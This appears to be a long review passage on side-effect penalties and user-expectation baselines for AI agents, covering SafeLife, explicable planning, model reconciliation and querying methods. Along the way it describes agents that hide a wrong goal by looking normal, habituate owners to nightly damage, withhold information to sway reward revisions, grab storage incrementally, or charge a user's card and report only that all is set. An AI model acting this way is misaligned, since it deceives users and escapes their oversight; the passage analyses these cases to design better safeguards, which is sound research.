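Turner and colleagues then used SafeLife, a set of much larger game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The worlds have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward ignored existing green patterns, and the experimenters scored side effects by comparing the final positions of green cells with their expected positions had the agent not been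 there.

Random values for each state would have been too hard to learn at this scale. The researchers instead let the agent explore for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward, and then trained on the real task while λ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

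| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty applied to every cell that differed from its starting state. In the three tasks where no cells appeared at random, it also kept side effects low, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

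These results are encouraging, though the researchers tested the agents on their training levels. In a separate test, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. Adding more auxiliary rewards made the results worse, though it had improved them in the gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why. At a final λ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A recent successor, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), adjusts λ while the agent works, raising it after violations and lowering it otherwise to keep the long-run violation rate near a chosen target.

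### Meeting expectations within a safety bound

A designer can also treat safety as a limit and let the user's expectations decide among the plans that respect it. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, give the robot two models: its own model of the world, and an estimate of what the human believes about the robot and its surroundings. The robot chooses the policy π that maximizes

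V_H(π), subject to V_R(π, s) ≥ δ · V_R(π\*, s) in every state s

V_H is the policy's return, or total discounted reward, in the human's model. Hanni and colleagues assume that the human is rational, so the higher a policy's return in her model, the more she expects it. V_R is the return in the robot's own model, π\* is the best policy in that model, and δ is a safety bound between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With δ at 0.9, the robot may give up at most a tenth of its best possible return to match her expectations.

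In their main example, a robot hands a box to a person at a table. She expects it at the near spot, beside a cup, but can't tell whether the cup contains water. Suppose the far spot is worth 10 to the robot, and so is the near spot if the cup is empty. If the cup is full, the near spot carries a 5% chance of a spill, which subtracts 100, so it is worth only 5 on average. With δ at 0.9, the robot must choose a spot worth at least 9, so it uses the near spot when the cup is empty and the far spot when it is full. A planner without this bound, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, would choose the near spot in both cases if the weight on matching her expectations were too large.

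Hanni and colleagues tested the method in simulated worlds and on a real robot. In one simulation, an agent had to walk past a cliff. It could walk safely along the edge, but the human thought it might slip and expected it to stay as far away as possible. With δ at 0.95, the agent took a path between the edge and the route the human expected. In another simulation, the agent's best policy was to collect two coins while staying close to a monster, but the human expected it to keep its distance and collect only one. With δ at 0.90, the agent took a longer route, kept a cautious distance from the monster and collected both coins.

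The real robot had to bring a napkin to a person at a dining table, where a vase of water restricted its arm. Its best plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, away from her, but she expected it beside her plate. With δ at 0.85, the robot drove around the table and put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase first. Moving the vase would be a change relative to an inaction baseline, but the bound set by δ limits only how much return the robot gives up.

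Finding these policies takes a lot of computation. A cliff world of 4 by 5 squares has about 4.3 billion possible policies. With δ at 0.90, an exact search examined about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes, while a greedy search found one acceptable policy in under a second. Larger worlds required grouping similar states together. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) developed a related method for agents that learn their behaviour.

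The protection the bound gives depends on the robot's own reward. If that reward includes chipped cups, the bound limits the chipping even when the owner expects it. The bound doesn't protect the village's wells unless the robot's reward includes them. It doesn't help against power-seeking either, because extra power usually raises the robot's return, which makes the bound easier to satisfy.

Hanni and colleagues note that their formulation can use a separate cost function in the constraint if the two models differ only in their rewards. They didn't test impact relative to inaction as that cost, but a designer could use it. The demolition robot would need a limit of at least 100 changed features. A limit of 101 would also let it break the fence, but it would still use the gate if its user expects that. A limit on gains in attainable utility could stop an agent from taking administrator rights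 that everyone expects it to take. Someone would still have to decide how much change and how much power to allow for each task.

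## When is a surprising action harmless, and what does avoiding it cost?

The taxi driver who likes all destinations equally can be very surprised by an address without being any better or worse off. If she thought 1,000 addresses were equally likely, the one she hears has a surprisal of 6.91. Throwing away the books in the earlier example had a surprisal of only 4.61.

In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader called Slider objected to Turner with the example of a driver who is given an address. The address changes where she will drive next, and Slider thought such a change should count as an impact even if it was neither a gain nor a loss. Turner replied that one can reasonably measure how much someone's plans change, or how much information she receives, but that his theory was about how well she can get what she wants. His measure seems better suited to a safeguard, because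 people don't need protection from a change of plan that leaves them no worse off. It also covers harmful replanning, as when a passenger changes the address every five minutes, which wastes the driver's time and leaves her less able to get what she wants with each change.

### Routes, methods and windfalls

Suppose a robot fetches a parcel by the back door when its owner expected it to use the front. The parcel ends up on the table either way. If the robot disturbs nothing on the way, an impact penalty measured against inaction is the same for both routes, and one measured against the expected action is zero. A surprisal penalty is higher for the back door. The plan is also less explicable if the owner thinks the back way is longer.

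Surprising actions are harder to judge when they are better than the expected ones. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi et al., 2016) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes in a few sharp, calculated moves. These may be the best moves for a car that senses and steers better than a person, but a passenger who assumes it drives only as well as she does will find them reckless. An impact measure that compares only the cars' final positions would give the sharp moves the same score as a gentle lane change. But the passenger's fright is bad for her even if she was never in danger, so whether the manoeuvre counts as harmless depends on whether the measure includes how she feels.

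Impact penalties can also discourage unplanned benefits. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the controller of their chemical plant discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, which it ought to do. Suppose it could remove 5 tonnes of the gas from the air, and the penalty is λ for every tonne of any gas added or removed. The controller is rewarded only for production, so capturing the gas adds no reward and incurs a penalty of 5λ. Even a tiny λ is enough to stop it, because there is no task reward to offset the penalty, as there is when damage is necessary for the task. The expected-action baseline gives the same 5λ penalty if the operator didn't foresee the capture, and a surprisal penalty discourages it as well.

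A measure that counts only losses would remove the 5λ, but it would give the controller no reason either to capture the gas or to leave it alone. To make it capture the gas, the designer has to give credit for good changes, which means saying which changes are good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and notes that nobody needs to avoid a side effect everyone likes. However, it is hard to know beforehand that everyone will like a side effect.

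The better an agent is at finding these windfalls, the more benefit would be lost if a penalty blocked them. Lindner and colleagues concede that very good surprises might be unlikely, but a capable agent could look for them rather than come across them at random.

### What a ban on surprise rules out

A surprisal penalty is highest for methods the user has never thought of. If she gives a method no probability at all, its penalty is infinite, however well it works. A designer could set aside 1% for "something else", but that 1% has to cover every unforeseen action. If it is spread evenly over 1,000 of them, each has a surprisal of 11.5 nats, so a clever shortcut is penalized as heavily as setting fire to the kitchen. The agent is left with the methods its user can foresee, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent that knows more than she does.

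Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the plans a person expects may also be beyond the robot's abilities or have far too high a cost. Their planner, like Zhang and colleagues', therefore weighs a plan's cost as well as its distance from the expected plan. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they write out a full model of what the person thinks the robot can do and at what cost, so a program can generate the plans she would expect.

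They compare the robot's plan with the nearest expected plan in three ways:

- the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans
- the share of causal links, where one action makes the next possible, that appear in only one
- the average difference between the states that the plans pass through

The researchers studied how these distances relate to what people find odd by having volunteers mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not. A plan's score is the share of its actions marked explicable. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict this score from the three distances.

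The planner builds plans one action at a time, always extending the partial plan with the highest predicted score. It can't stop at the first complete plan, because later actions can raise or lower the score. It keeps searching loop-free plans up to a cost limit and finds more explicable ones as it goes.

In a test with a simulated car, 20 licensed drivers judged 40 training plans and answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave. The researchers built the human's model from the majority answers, leaving out two questions on which opinions were too divided. All 20 drivers wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. Because the questions asked what the car should do, the model probably mixes what the drivers expected with what they wanted.

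Ten people then judged plans for 13 test problems. The explicable plan scored higher than the most efficient plan on all 13. It was just as efficient in six of them and less efficient in the other seven. Sometimes only the order of actions mattered. For example, a car looked odd if it drifted into the next lane before signalling, but not if it signalled first.

In the other test, a robot with one arm delivered drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The explicable plan was less efficient on all eight test problems because the robot made separate trips for drinks and devices. Nine people gave these plans higher scores than the most efficient plans, and gave the lowest scores to plans where the robot stacked cups on top of devices.

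However, balancing a cup on a laptop isn't harmless. The expert who wrote the human's model for this test penalized risky actions because they could damage the items, so the extra trips did protect against spills. Signalling late isn't harmless either, since other drivers rely on the indicator. Much of what people found odd in both tests was also dangerous, so what the agent gave up in them is a poor guide to what it would give up by avoiding harmless surprises.

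People may be willing to give up some performance for predictability itself. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), participants chose settings for an AI partner in a cooking game. In three layouts, they tended to encourage one of the partner's jobs and discourage the other, although other settings offered equal or better expected results. The paper interprets this as some indication that they valued a predictable partner over a higher score.

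The most predictable motion isn't always the most helpful. Persiani and Hellström describe experiments by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which people working with a robot arm preferred "legible" movements, which made the robot's goal obvious, to the most efficient and predictable ones. The legible movements covered more distance.

What a robot signals also matters. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compared five ways for a robot to move along a hallway towards a person. Two showed which side the robot would pass on and adapted as the person moved. People rated these as more competent than motion that gave no such signal, and they walked less abruptly. When the robot's motion signalled its destination instead, people rated it the least competent of the legible versions and moved more abruptly than with any version that signalled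 a side. Someone in a hallway has to decide which way to step, and knowing the robot's destination doesn't help much with that. If this holds elsewhere, a robot could keep much of its freedom by being predictable only about what people need to know to choose their next move.

### Telling the user instead

The robot can also keep its surprising plan and change what the user expects. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats behaving as expected and explaining as two ways to close the gap between how the agent works and how its user thinks it works.

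Model reconciliation closes the gap by correcting the user's model. If a plan π looks wasteful to her, the agent looks for the cheapest explanation that makes it look like the best plan:

minimize C_E(E), such that π is optimal in M_H + E

M_H is her model of the agent and its surroundings, E is a set of facts to tell her, and C_E(E) is the cost of conveying them. M_H + E is her model after she learns those facts.

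*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) applies this to the robot and its commander in the disaster-struck building. The robot's best route uses a passage that the commander believes is on fire. If the robot tells her that the passage is clear, she will know the route is possible, but she may still wonder why the robot doesn't take the shorter route on her map. The robot must also tell her that the shorter route is blocked.

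Expectation-aware planning treats each of these messages as an action with its own cost, so a single search finds both the robot's route and its explanations. Safe explicable planning limits what a robot may give up to meet a person's expectations, whereas this method can also change those expectations. In the researchers' example, an ordinary step costs 10, going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. When a message costs 1, the robot takes its own best route and sends both messages. When a message costs 100, the robot sends only the message about the blocked passage and goes through a door that the commander thinks is locked. It doesn't have to tell her the door is unlocked, because she learns this when the robot opens it. If the designer replaces the requirement that the plan look optimal to her with a penalty for looking wasteful, the robot takes the same route and sends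 no message.

Chakraborti and colleagues used maps of a similar building to test explanations on people. In the main study, 27 participants played the commander on 12 maps each. The robot proposed a route, and the player decided whether it was the best possible or merely workable. Players earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty.

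| Plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of facts explained |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| Best on the player's map | 16 | None |

Full conformity nearly tripled the cost of the robot's plan. That ratio is rough because the averages come from different mixes of maps, but the gap is large. Most players who asked for an explanation went on to judge the route correctly, and most said their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

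Even when the route was already the best on their own map, players asked for an explanation about a third of the time, though this was less often than when it wasn't. The researchers attribute these requests to the game's incentives and to the effort of checking a route. The incentives were strong, since a correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one. Asking was therefore worthwhile whenever it raised a player's chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. Players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other, which suggests that a designer may have to adjust the balance between conforming and explaining for each user.

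In a companion study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Those not told to be brief mostly listed every difference between the two maps. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly gave just enough to show that the route was the best, which is the goal of model reconciliation.

### Can the user still spot a failure?

The best argument for avoiding even harmless surprises is that a user who can't predict an agent can't easily tell a harmless oddity from the start of a failure. As an invented example, suppose a robot works 1,000 shifts, has a fault in 10 of them, and does something odd in 5 of those 10. If it also does something odd in 1% of its fault-free shifts, its owner sees about 15 odd shifts, 5 of them failures, and it makes sense for her to check every one. If it does something odd in 20% of its fault-free shifts,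 she sees about 203 odd shifts, still with only 5 failures, and she will probably stop checking.

This argument applies only if someone is watching and can step in. An owner who is out all day loses little if the robot cleans the kitchen in a strange order. The argument also applies only to failures that look odd. If the robot chips a cup every night, its owner has no reason to be alarmed by another chipped cup, even if the robot is otherwise predictable.

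A penalty on surprise can even make failures harder to spot, because it affects faulty shifts as well as healthy ones. Suppose it cuts the share of odd shifts to 1% whether or not the robot has a fault. The owner then sees about 10 odd shifts, and most likely none of them is a failure. The defence is therefore most convincing for faults the robot can't hide, such as a broken wheel, and least convincing for an agent that has learned a wrong goal and also learned to look normal. Kulkarni and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an agent deceives people by conforming to their mistaken expectations.

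Prior notice would answer much of the defence. If the robot announces 19 out of every 20 harmless oddities in advance, the unannounced ones fall from 20% of healthy shifts to 1%. The owner is back to checking about 15 shifts, 5 of them failures, and the robot can keep its better methods. But she also has to read about 188 notices. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that explanations add to the mental load of someone in a critical job, and that some settings don't allow communication at all. In such settings, they think behaving as expected is the better or only choice.

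A notice is also only as reliable as the information behind it. A robot with a faulty sensor might report that a clear corridor is blocked, and its commander would accept the detour as explained. Chakraborti and colleagues' study doesn't show how often people would catch such a mistake, because the researchers never showed players an unworkable plan, though they threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting one. Announcing a harmful action helps only if the user has time to object and the agent waits for her answer.

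## What if the user's expectations are wrong, vague or shaped by the agent?

A robot's owner might expect it to wash a wool jumper at 60 degrees because she wrongly thinks wool can stand it. She predicts the action correctly, but the wash still ruins the jumper. The expected-action baseline doesn't protect her, because it uses the action's real result and so already includes the shrunken jumper. Other users have no definite expectation, or have one they picked up from the agent's own behaviour.

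### Two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study wrong expectations using a world with three states. The agent starts in front of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can't act after pressing either. Its supervisor wants the safe state but has the switches confused. She might think, for example, that the left switch is the safe one when it is the right.

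She has to express her wish as a reward. Since the agent can't act after the press, the reward can depend only on which switch it presses. She would accept only a reward that favours the left switch, because she believes that switch leads to safety. An agent that maximizes this reward presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that favoured the right switch would give her the result she wants, but she would reject it as a mistake. So no reward both satisfies her in her own model and gives the result she wants in the real world. This example proves the paper's first theorem, which is only that such cases exist, not that they are common.

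The example works because the reward depends on the action. If the supervisor could instead reward the agent for arriving in the safe state, she would accept that reward too, and the agent would press the right switch because it knows how the switches are wired. The distinction between actions and states also matters for baselines. Suppose she gives the left switch a probability of 0.99, and the deviation measure is 1 if the end state differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise.

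| Penalty | Left switch (unsafe) | Right switch (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Deviation from the real result of the action she expects | 0 | 1 |
| Deviation from inaction | 1 | 1 |
| Deviation from the result she expects | 1 | 0 |

The surprisal penalty and the expected-action baseline both favour the unsafe state. The inaction baseline treats the two switches alike unless the measure gives more weight to the unsafe state. Only a comparison with the expected result favours the safe switch, so when a user misunderstands how things work, her expectations about outcomes are a better guide than those about actions.

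### Expectations as limits on where the agent goes

A wish about the final result can leave out too much, because people also care about what happens on the way. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore describe an expectation as a limit on how often the agent visits certain states:

Σ x^π(s) ∘ k, summed over the states s in a set S_e

Here x^π(s) is the occupancy frequency, which is how often policy π visits state s, with later visits discounted. The symbol ∘ stands for one of <, >, ≤, ≥ or =, and k is a number from 0 to 1. The supervisor expects a frequency of exactly 0 for the unsafe state and above 0 for the safe one. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that the formula can express what people want, not that people think in such numbers.

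The framework uses two models of the task. D^H is what the user believes about the agent's actions and their effects, and D^R is the model the agent plans with. A reward is acceptable to the user if every policy she thinks the agent might choose under it meets all her expectations in D^H. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in D^R violates any of those expectations in D^R. A user who is wrong about the world can therefore misspecify a reward even if she makes no mistake in writing it.

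"Expectation" here means something the user wants and thinks her reward will bring about. The owner who predicts that her clumsy robot will chip a cup doesn't have a chipped cup in her expectation set, because she doesn't want it. This definition keeps predicted damage from counting as expected, but the agent has to find out what she wants, which a forecast of its behaviour alone wouldn't include.

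### Working out what to ask

The agent sees only the reward, not the user's expectation set. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm works backwards from the reward, on the assumption that the user expects the agent to choose a policy that is optimal in her model. If one of those policies passed through a state she wanted the agent to avoid, she would have written a different reward. So in her model, no optimal policy visits a state she wants the agent to avoid, and every optimal policy visits all the states she wants it to visit.

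These conditions give the agent a list of states to avoid and a list of states to visit. Both lists are usually too long, since a policy may miss a state only because it is out of the way. The agent looks for a policy in the real world that obeys both lists. If there isn't one, it finds the policy with the smallest total violation and asks the user whether it really needs to avoid or visit the states involved. Each answer either confirms a requirement or removes it. The agent repeats this until it finds a policy that works or establishes that none exists.

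People use rewards partly as hints about how to do a job, so the simpler rule of avoiding every state with a low reward would be unreliable. When specifying rewards, people also leave out things they consider impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. They made each user's model by slightly altering the real map, for example by moving obstacles or leaving out a movable walkway. They compared the algorithm with a modified form of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Their version gave a positive reward to every state on the list to visit and a negative one to every state on the list to avoid, then planned without asking any questions. They also tried minimax-regret querying, which solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The table gives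 averages for the largest grid of each kind.

| World | Grid | Questions asked | Time taken | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

The querying algorithm broke no expectations, but its design guaranteed this. A program stood in for the user and answered from the true list of expectations, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a user misunderstands a question or loses patience. Inverse reward design couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mainly shows that asking helps. Fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 squares, but an owner who only wants the robot to cross a room would find that a lot.

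The guarantee also depends on the agent knowing D^H exactly. If the agent is wrong about what the user believes, it may leave a state she wants to avoid off its list and so never ask her about it.

### When the agent has to guess what the user believes

A user's beliefs about an agent can be out of date. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) gives the example of someone in a greenhouse who has worked with an earlier model of the robot and assumes the new one has the same abilities. Even an agent that knows about the mistake may be unable to do what the user expects, because there may be no plan that works both in reality and under the user's beliefs.

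*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the known user model with a set of candidates. In its example, a tourist asks for a way to the art museum. She doesn't know the city has a metro. She thinks every route involves crossing the river and walking through the centre, so she doesn't mention either. The metro gets her to the museum, but she misses those sights.

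Tulli and colleagues use the word "bottleneck" for a state that every route to the goal must pass through. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all the candidate models, since any of them could be something the tourist wants but thought too obvious to say. It asks about them only when it can't include them all in its plan. In most of the 8-by-8 test grids, the agent needed about 3 questions, compared with nearly 12 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. Computer programs again stood in for the users. The method handles doubt about what one person believes, but if her actual beliefs aren't among the candidates, it can miss a bottleneck just as the earlier algorithm can miss a state.

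A rough model of the user's expectations may be enough. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study people who judge an AI's behaviour without seeing it properly. They describe an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A designer who knows that the evaluators believed they saw a grasp can attribute their approval to grasping. Lang and Forré show mathematically that the designer's model of these beliefs needn't be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent every set of values and judgments that the true model allows. They haven't tested this on people.

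A language model can ask what a user meant, but it may act without asking. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who tells a banking chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot does what she asked, but it pays immediately from her current account and leaves her with overdraft fees.

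Sikes and Sreedharan gave moderately sized open language models planning problems in which the user had false beliefs and the agent knew only some of her goals. The models saw the plan she expected and had to name all her goals. None asked a question unprompted, but the prompt hardly invited questions, since it asked directly for the list of goals. The researchers then told the models to ask questions and had another language model answer as the user.

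The effect of asking questions depended on the model and the type of problem. On one set of block-stacking puzzles, Gemma's share of completely correct answers rose from 13% to 42%. On a set of planetary rover problems, Qwen's fell from 52% to 37%. After asking questions, both models more often added goals the user didn't have. The simulated user sometimes made false statements, so the drop doesn't show that asking a real user questions would make the answers worse.

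### Expectations that people can't state

All these methods assume that the user has an expectation, even if the agent doesn't know what it is. Krakovna doubted this in her exchange with Shah. She said that when someone's behaviour surprises her, part of her often thinks she should have predicted it from their past behaviour. If people disagree with themselves in this way, there may be no correct answer about what they expected.

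The penalty can depend heavily on whether the designer uses the user's estimate from before or after the action. If a user gave an action a probability of 10% beforehand but says afterwards that 60% would have been more sensible, its surprisal falls from 2.30 to 0.51 nats. Asking beforehand avoids hindsight bias, but the user may not have thought about the action until someone mentioned it.

People also discover some of their wishes only when they see a result. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the messages people sent after a chatbot's first reply to identify what they had hoped to get. They collected 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 conversations, about three per conversation. They then had six models guess the expectations from the first message alone. Even with ten guesses per conversation, the best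 model found only a limited share. The models were GPT-4o and five small ones, so newer systems may do better, but no model can detect a wish that the user hasn't formed yet.

*Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) proposes that designers do more of this work in advance, by filling in a table of people's unspoken expectations of each other and what each would require of the robot. This means fewer questions for the user but more work for the designer with every new kind of job.

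An inaction baseline needs a definition too, because it isn't always obvious what doing nothing means. For a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil, it could mean cutting the power, holding still, or never having picked up the pan. The designer also has to choose when the inaction starts, but can settle these questions once for each type of machine and test the answers in a simulator. Expectations can change with every user and every request, and the only way to check them is against the user's own report.

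### Users who disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben share a kitchen, and their robot finds leftovers a day past their date. Ana expects it to throw them out, and Ben expects it to leave them. Both think it might ask first. The designer could average the probabilities Ana and Ben assign to each action, or penalize each action by the larger of their two surprises.

| Action | Ana's credence | Ben's credence | Surprisal of the average | Surprisal to the more surprised user |
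|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the food out | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 3.91 |
| Leave it | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 3.91 |
| Ask first | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 2.53 |

Averaging the two people's surprise discourages the robot from asking and lets it side with either person. Counting only the more surprised person's reaction makes asking the best choice. That seems better here, but with a hundred users almost any action would surprise somebody, and the agent might hardly act at all. Kulkarni and colleagues could leave questions people disagreed on out of their car experiment, but a car on the road can't avoid situations where people's expectations differ.

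Some users' expectations differ systematically from the average. Leahy and Siu warn that common expectations may not hold for people who struggle to judge what others think, which can happen with autism or after a severe brain injury. A baseline built from the average user would fit these people worst.

With an inaction baseline, what would have happened to the leftovers doesn't depend on whom the designer asks. But people can still disagree about the deviation measure, because someone has to decide how bad it is to lose the food. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) use a classic result in economics to argue that combining many people's interests always requires a collective judgment about which values to pursue, and that some people will disagree with that judgment. Ana and Ben might agree completely about what the robot will do and still need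 such a judgment to decide what it should do.

### Announcing harm and repeating it

The agent can also change a user's expectations. In the file example, an announcement let the agent avoid causing felt impact when it acted. Announcements also lower surprisal. If a user thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent will delete her backups tonight, the deletion has a surprisal of 4.61. Once the agent tells her about it and she is 99% sure, the surprisal drops to 0.01, and an updated expected-action baseline includes the deletion.

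A surprisal penalty can close this loophole if it covers the agent's messages as well as its other actions. The surprisals of successive actions add up, and an announcement followed by a deletion can't be more probable than a deletion was before the announcement. As long as the user revises her probabilities consistently, the total is at least 4.61 whatever the agent says first. Unfortunately, an honest warning doesn't lower the total either.

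Repetition is harder to guard against. Suppose the owner of a dishwashing robot initially thinks there is a 1% chance that it will chip a cup on a given night, and she updates that estimate by a standard statistical rule as she watches. If the robot chips a cup every night, her estimate for night n is n/(99 + n).

| Night | Her probability of a chip | Surprisal of a chip | Surprisal of no chip |
|---|---|---|---|
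| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 101 | 0.505 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

From the hundredth night, the penalty is higher for washing carefully than for chipping a cup. Suppose careless washing saves time worth 1 a night and λ is 1. Careless washing scores 1 − 4.61 = −3.61 on the first night, so a robot that considers only that night will wash carefully. But over a year, chipping a cup every night scores about +128 in total, while washing carefully every night scores about −1.5. A robot that plans a year ahead therefore does better by getting its owner used to the damage.

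An agent that offsets its effects changes the world to match the baseline. Habituating the user also removes the mismatch, but by changing the baseline, which is the user's expectations. The agent can't do this when the baseline is what would have happened had it never acted, because its actions don't affect that.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions a result by Carroll and colleagues that training an AI on people's preferences can unintentionally reward it for manipulating those preferences if the training method assumes they never change.

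Designers can't forbid agents to change users' expectations, since every useful explanation does so. Honest notice differs from habituation in giving the user a chance to object. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for keeping agents aligned with their users, describes a user who asks an agent to book her flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses her saved personal card and reports only that everything is set. If it did this ten times and she noticed the charges, she would come to expect them without having agreed to them. A message before the payment would make the charge just as predictable, but she could still refuse it.

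A designer could therefore lift the penalty only for actions the user has approved, not for those she merely predicts. Her approval would also have to rest on a correct belief, unlike the evaluators' approval of the robot hand. If she lets the agent delete "old copies" because she thinks they are duplicates, her consent doesn't cover deleting the only backup.

### Freezing the expectation

If the user's expectations were recorded when she made her request and then kept fixed, the agent's later announcements wouldn't change the baseline. The agent could still tell her about a new plan, but doing so wouldn't reduce the penalty.

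A frozen baseline can't take account of new information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a designer's instructions to a contract, which can never cover everything. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Similarly, an agent with a frozen expectation would be penalized for changing a delivery after the road had flooded, even if its user would now want the change.

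Freezing the user's expectations also works only within a single job. If the robot chips a cup during tonight's washing-up, tonight's baseline stays the same, but the owner will expect slightly less when she makes tomorrow's request. To prevent this, the designer would have to keep using her expectations from the day she bought the robot, including all her early misunderstandings, like those of the person in the greenhouse.

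People who write contracts often leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. A designer could do the same by freezing the expectation and letting only the user's explicit approval change it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that when an agent foresees a revision to its reward, it may withhold information to influence that revision. The same risk would apply to revising the expectation.

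Even when an agent's requests are honest, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent asks each week for 5% more storage than it used the week before, and its user agrees each time because the increase is small. After a year, it uses more than twelve times as much storage as at the start. The latest expectation she approved shows her only that week's 5% increase, but a comparison with the agent doing nothing would show all the storage it has taken.

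## How do querying methods and the rules for deployed agents use the two criteria?

An agent that asks before every action is safe but nearly useless, but if it never asks, it relies on its designer having foreseen everything. Researchers have worked on how an agent should choose its questions, mostly by looking at what its plans would change. Companies that run language-model agents also have to decide when the agents should ask. Their published rules use impact, expectation and a third criterion, whether anyone gave the agent permission.

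### Asking about the changes that matter

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, start from a user who can't list everything that a household robot may or may not change. The robot describes its surroundings by features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. It knows that it may change some of them and must leave others alone, but it doesn't know about the rest. Until the user says otherwise, it treats every unknown feature as locked. It then looks for the policy that maximizes

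Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state s where a locked or unknown feature has changed

Here r is the reward, and x(s, a) is how often the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. This is a hard limit, so no reward can justify dirtying the carpet without permission.

In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. On the other routes the robot has to open a door, and on some of them it also has to move a box that may contain something fragile. The robot doesn't need to ask about every door and box in the building, because some aren't on any route it would choose, whatever the user said. To find the features worth asking about, the program plans as if it could change anything and records which features the plan changes. It then holds some of those features fixed and plans again, repeating this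 until no new ones appear.

If the robot can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it has to choose which features to ask about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh have it pick the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse off the robot ends up than if it had asked the best question about the same number of features.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot knows a safe route of 20 steps. Crossing the carpet would take 8 steps, opening the door and moving a box would take 10, and opening the door and walking around the box would take 14. The robot may ask about two of the three features. The table shows how many steps it loses by asking the wrong question.

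| The robot asks about | User allows only the carpet | User allows only the door | User allows the door and the box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Carpet and box | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Door and box | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. Asking about the box but not the door is a waste, because the robot can't use permission for the box without permission for the door.

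The researchers tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. It always found the question with the smallest worst-case regret, and did so faster than a search through every possible question. It outperformed a simpler, greedy method most when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four. When the robot could ask about nearly everything, the choice of method hardly mattered. But the number of plans to compute can double with each relevant feature, and this kind of querying was too slow for Mechergui and Sreedharan's problems.

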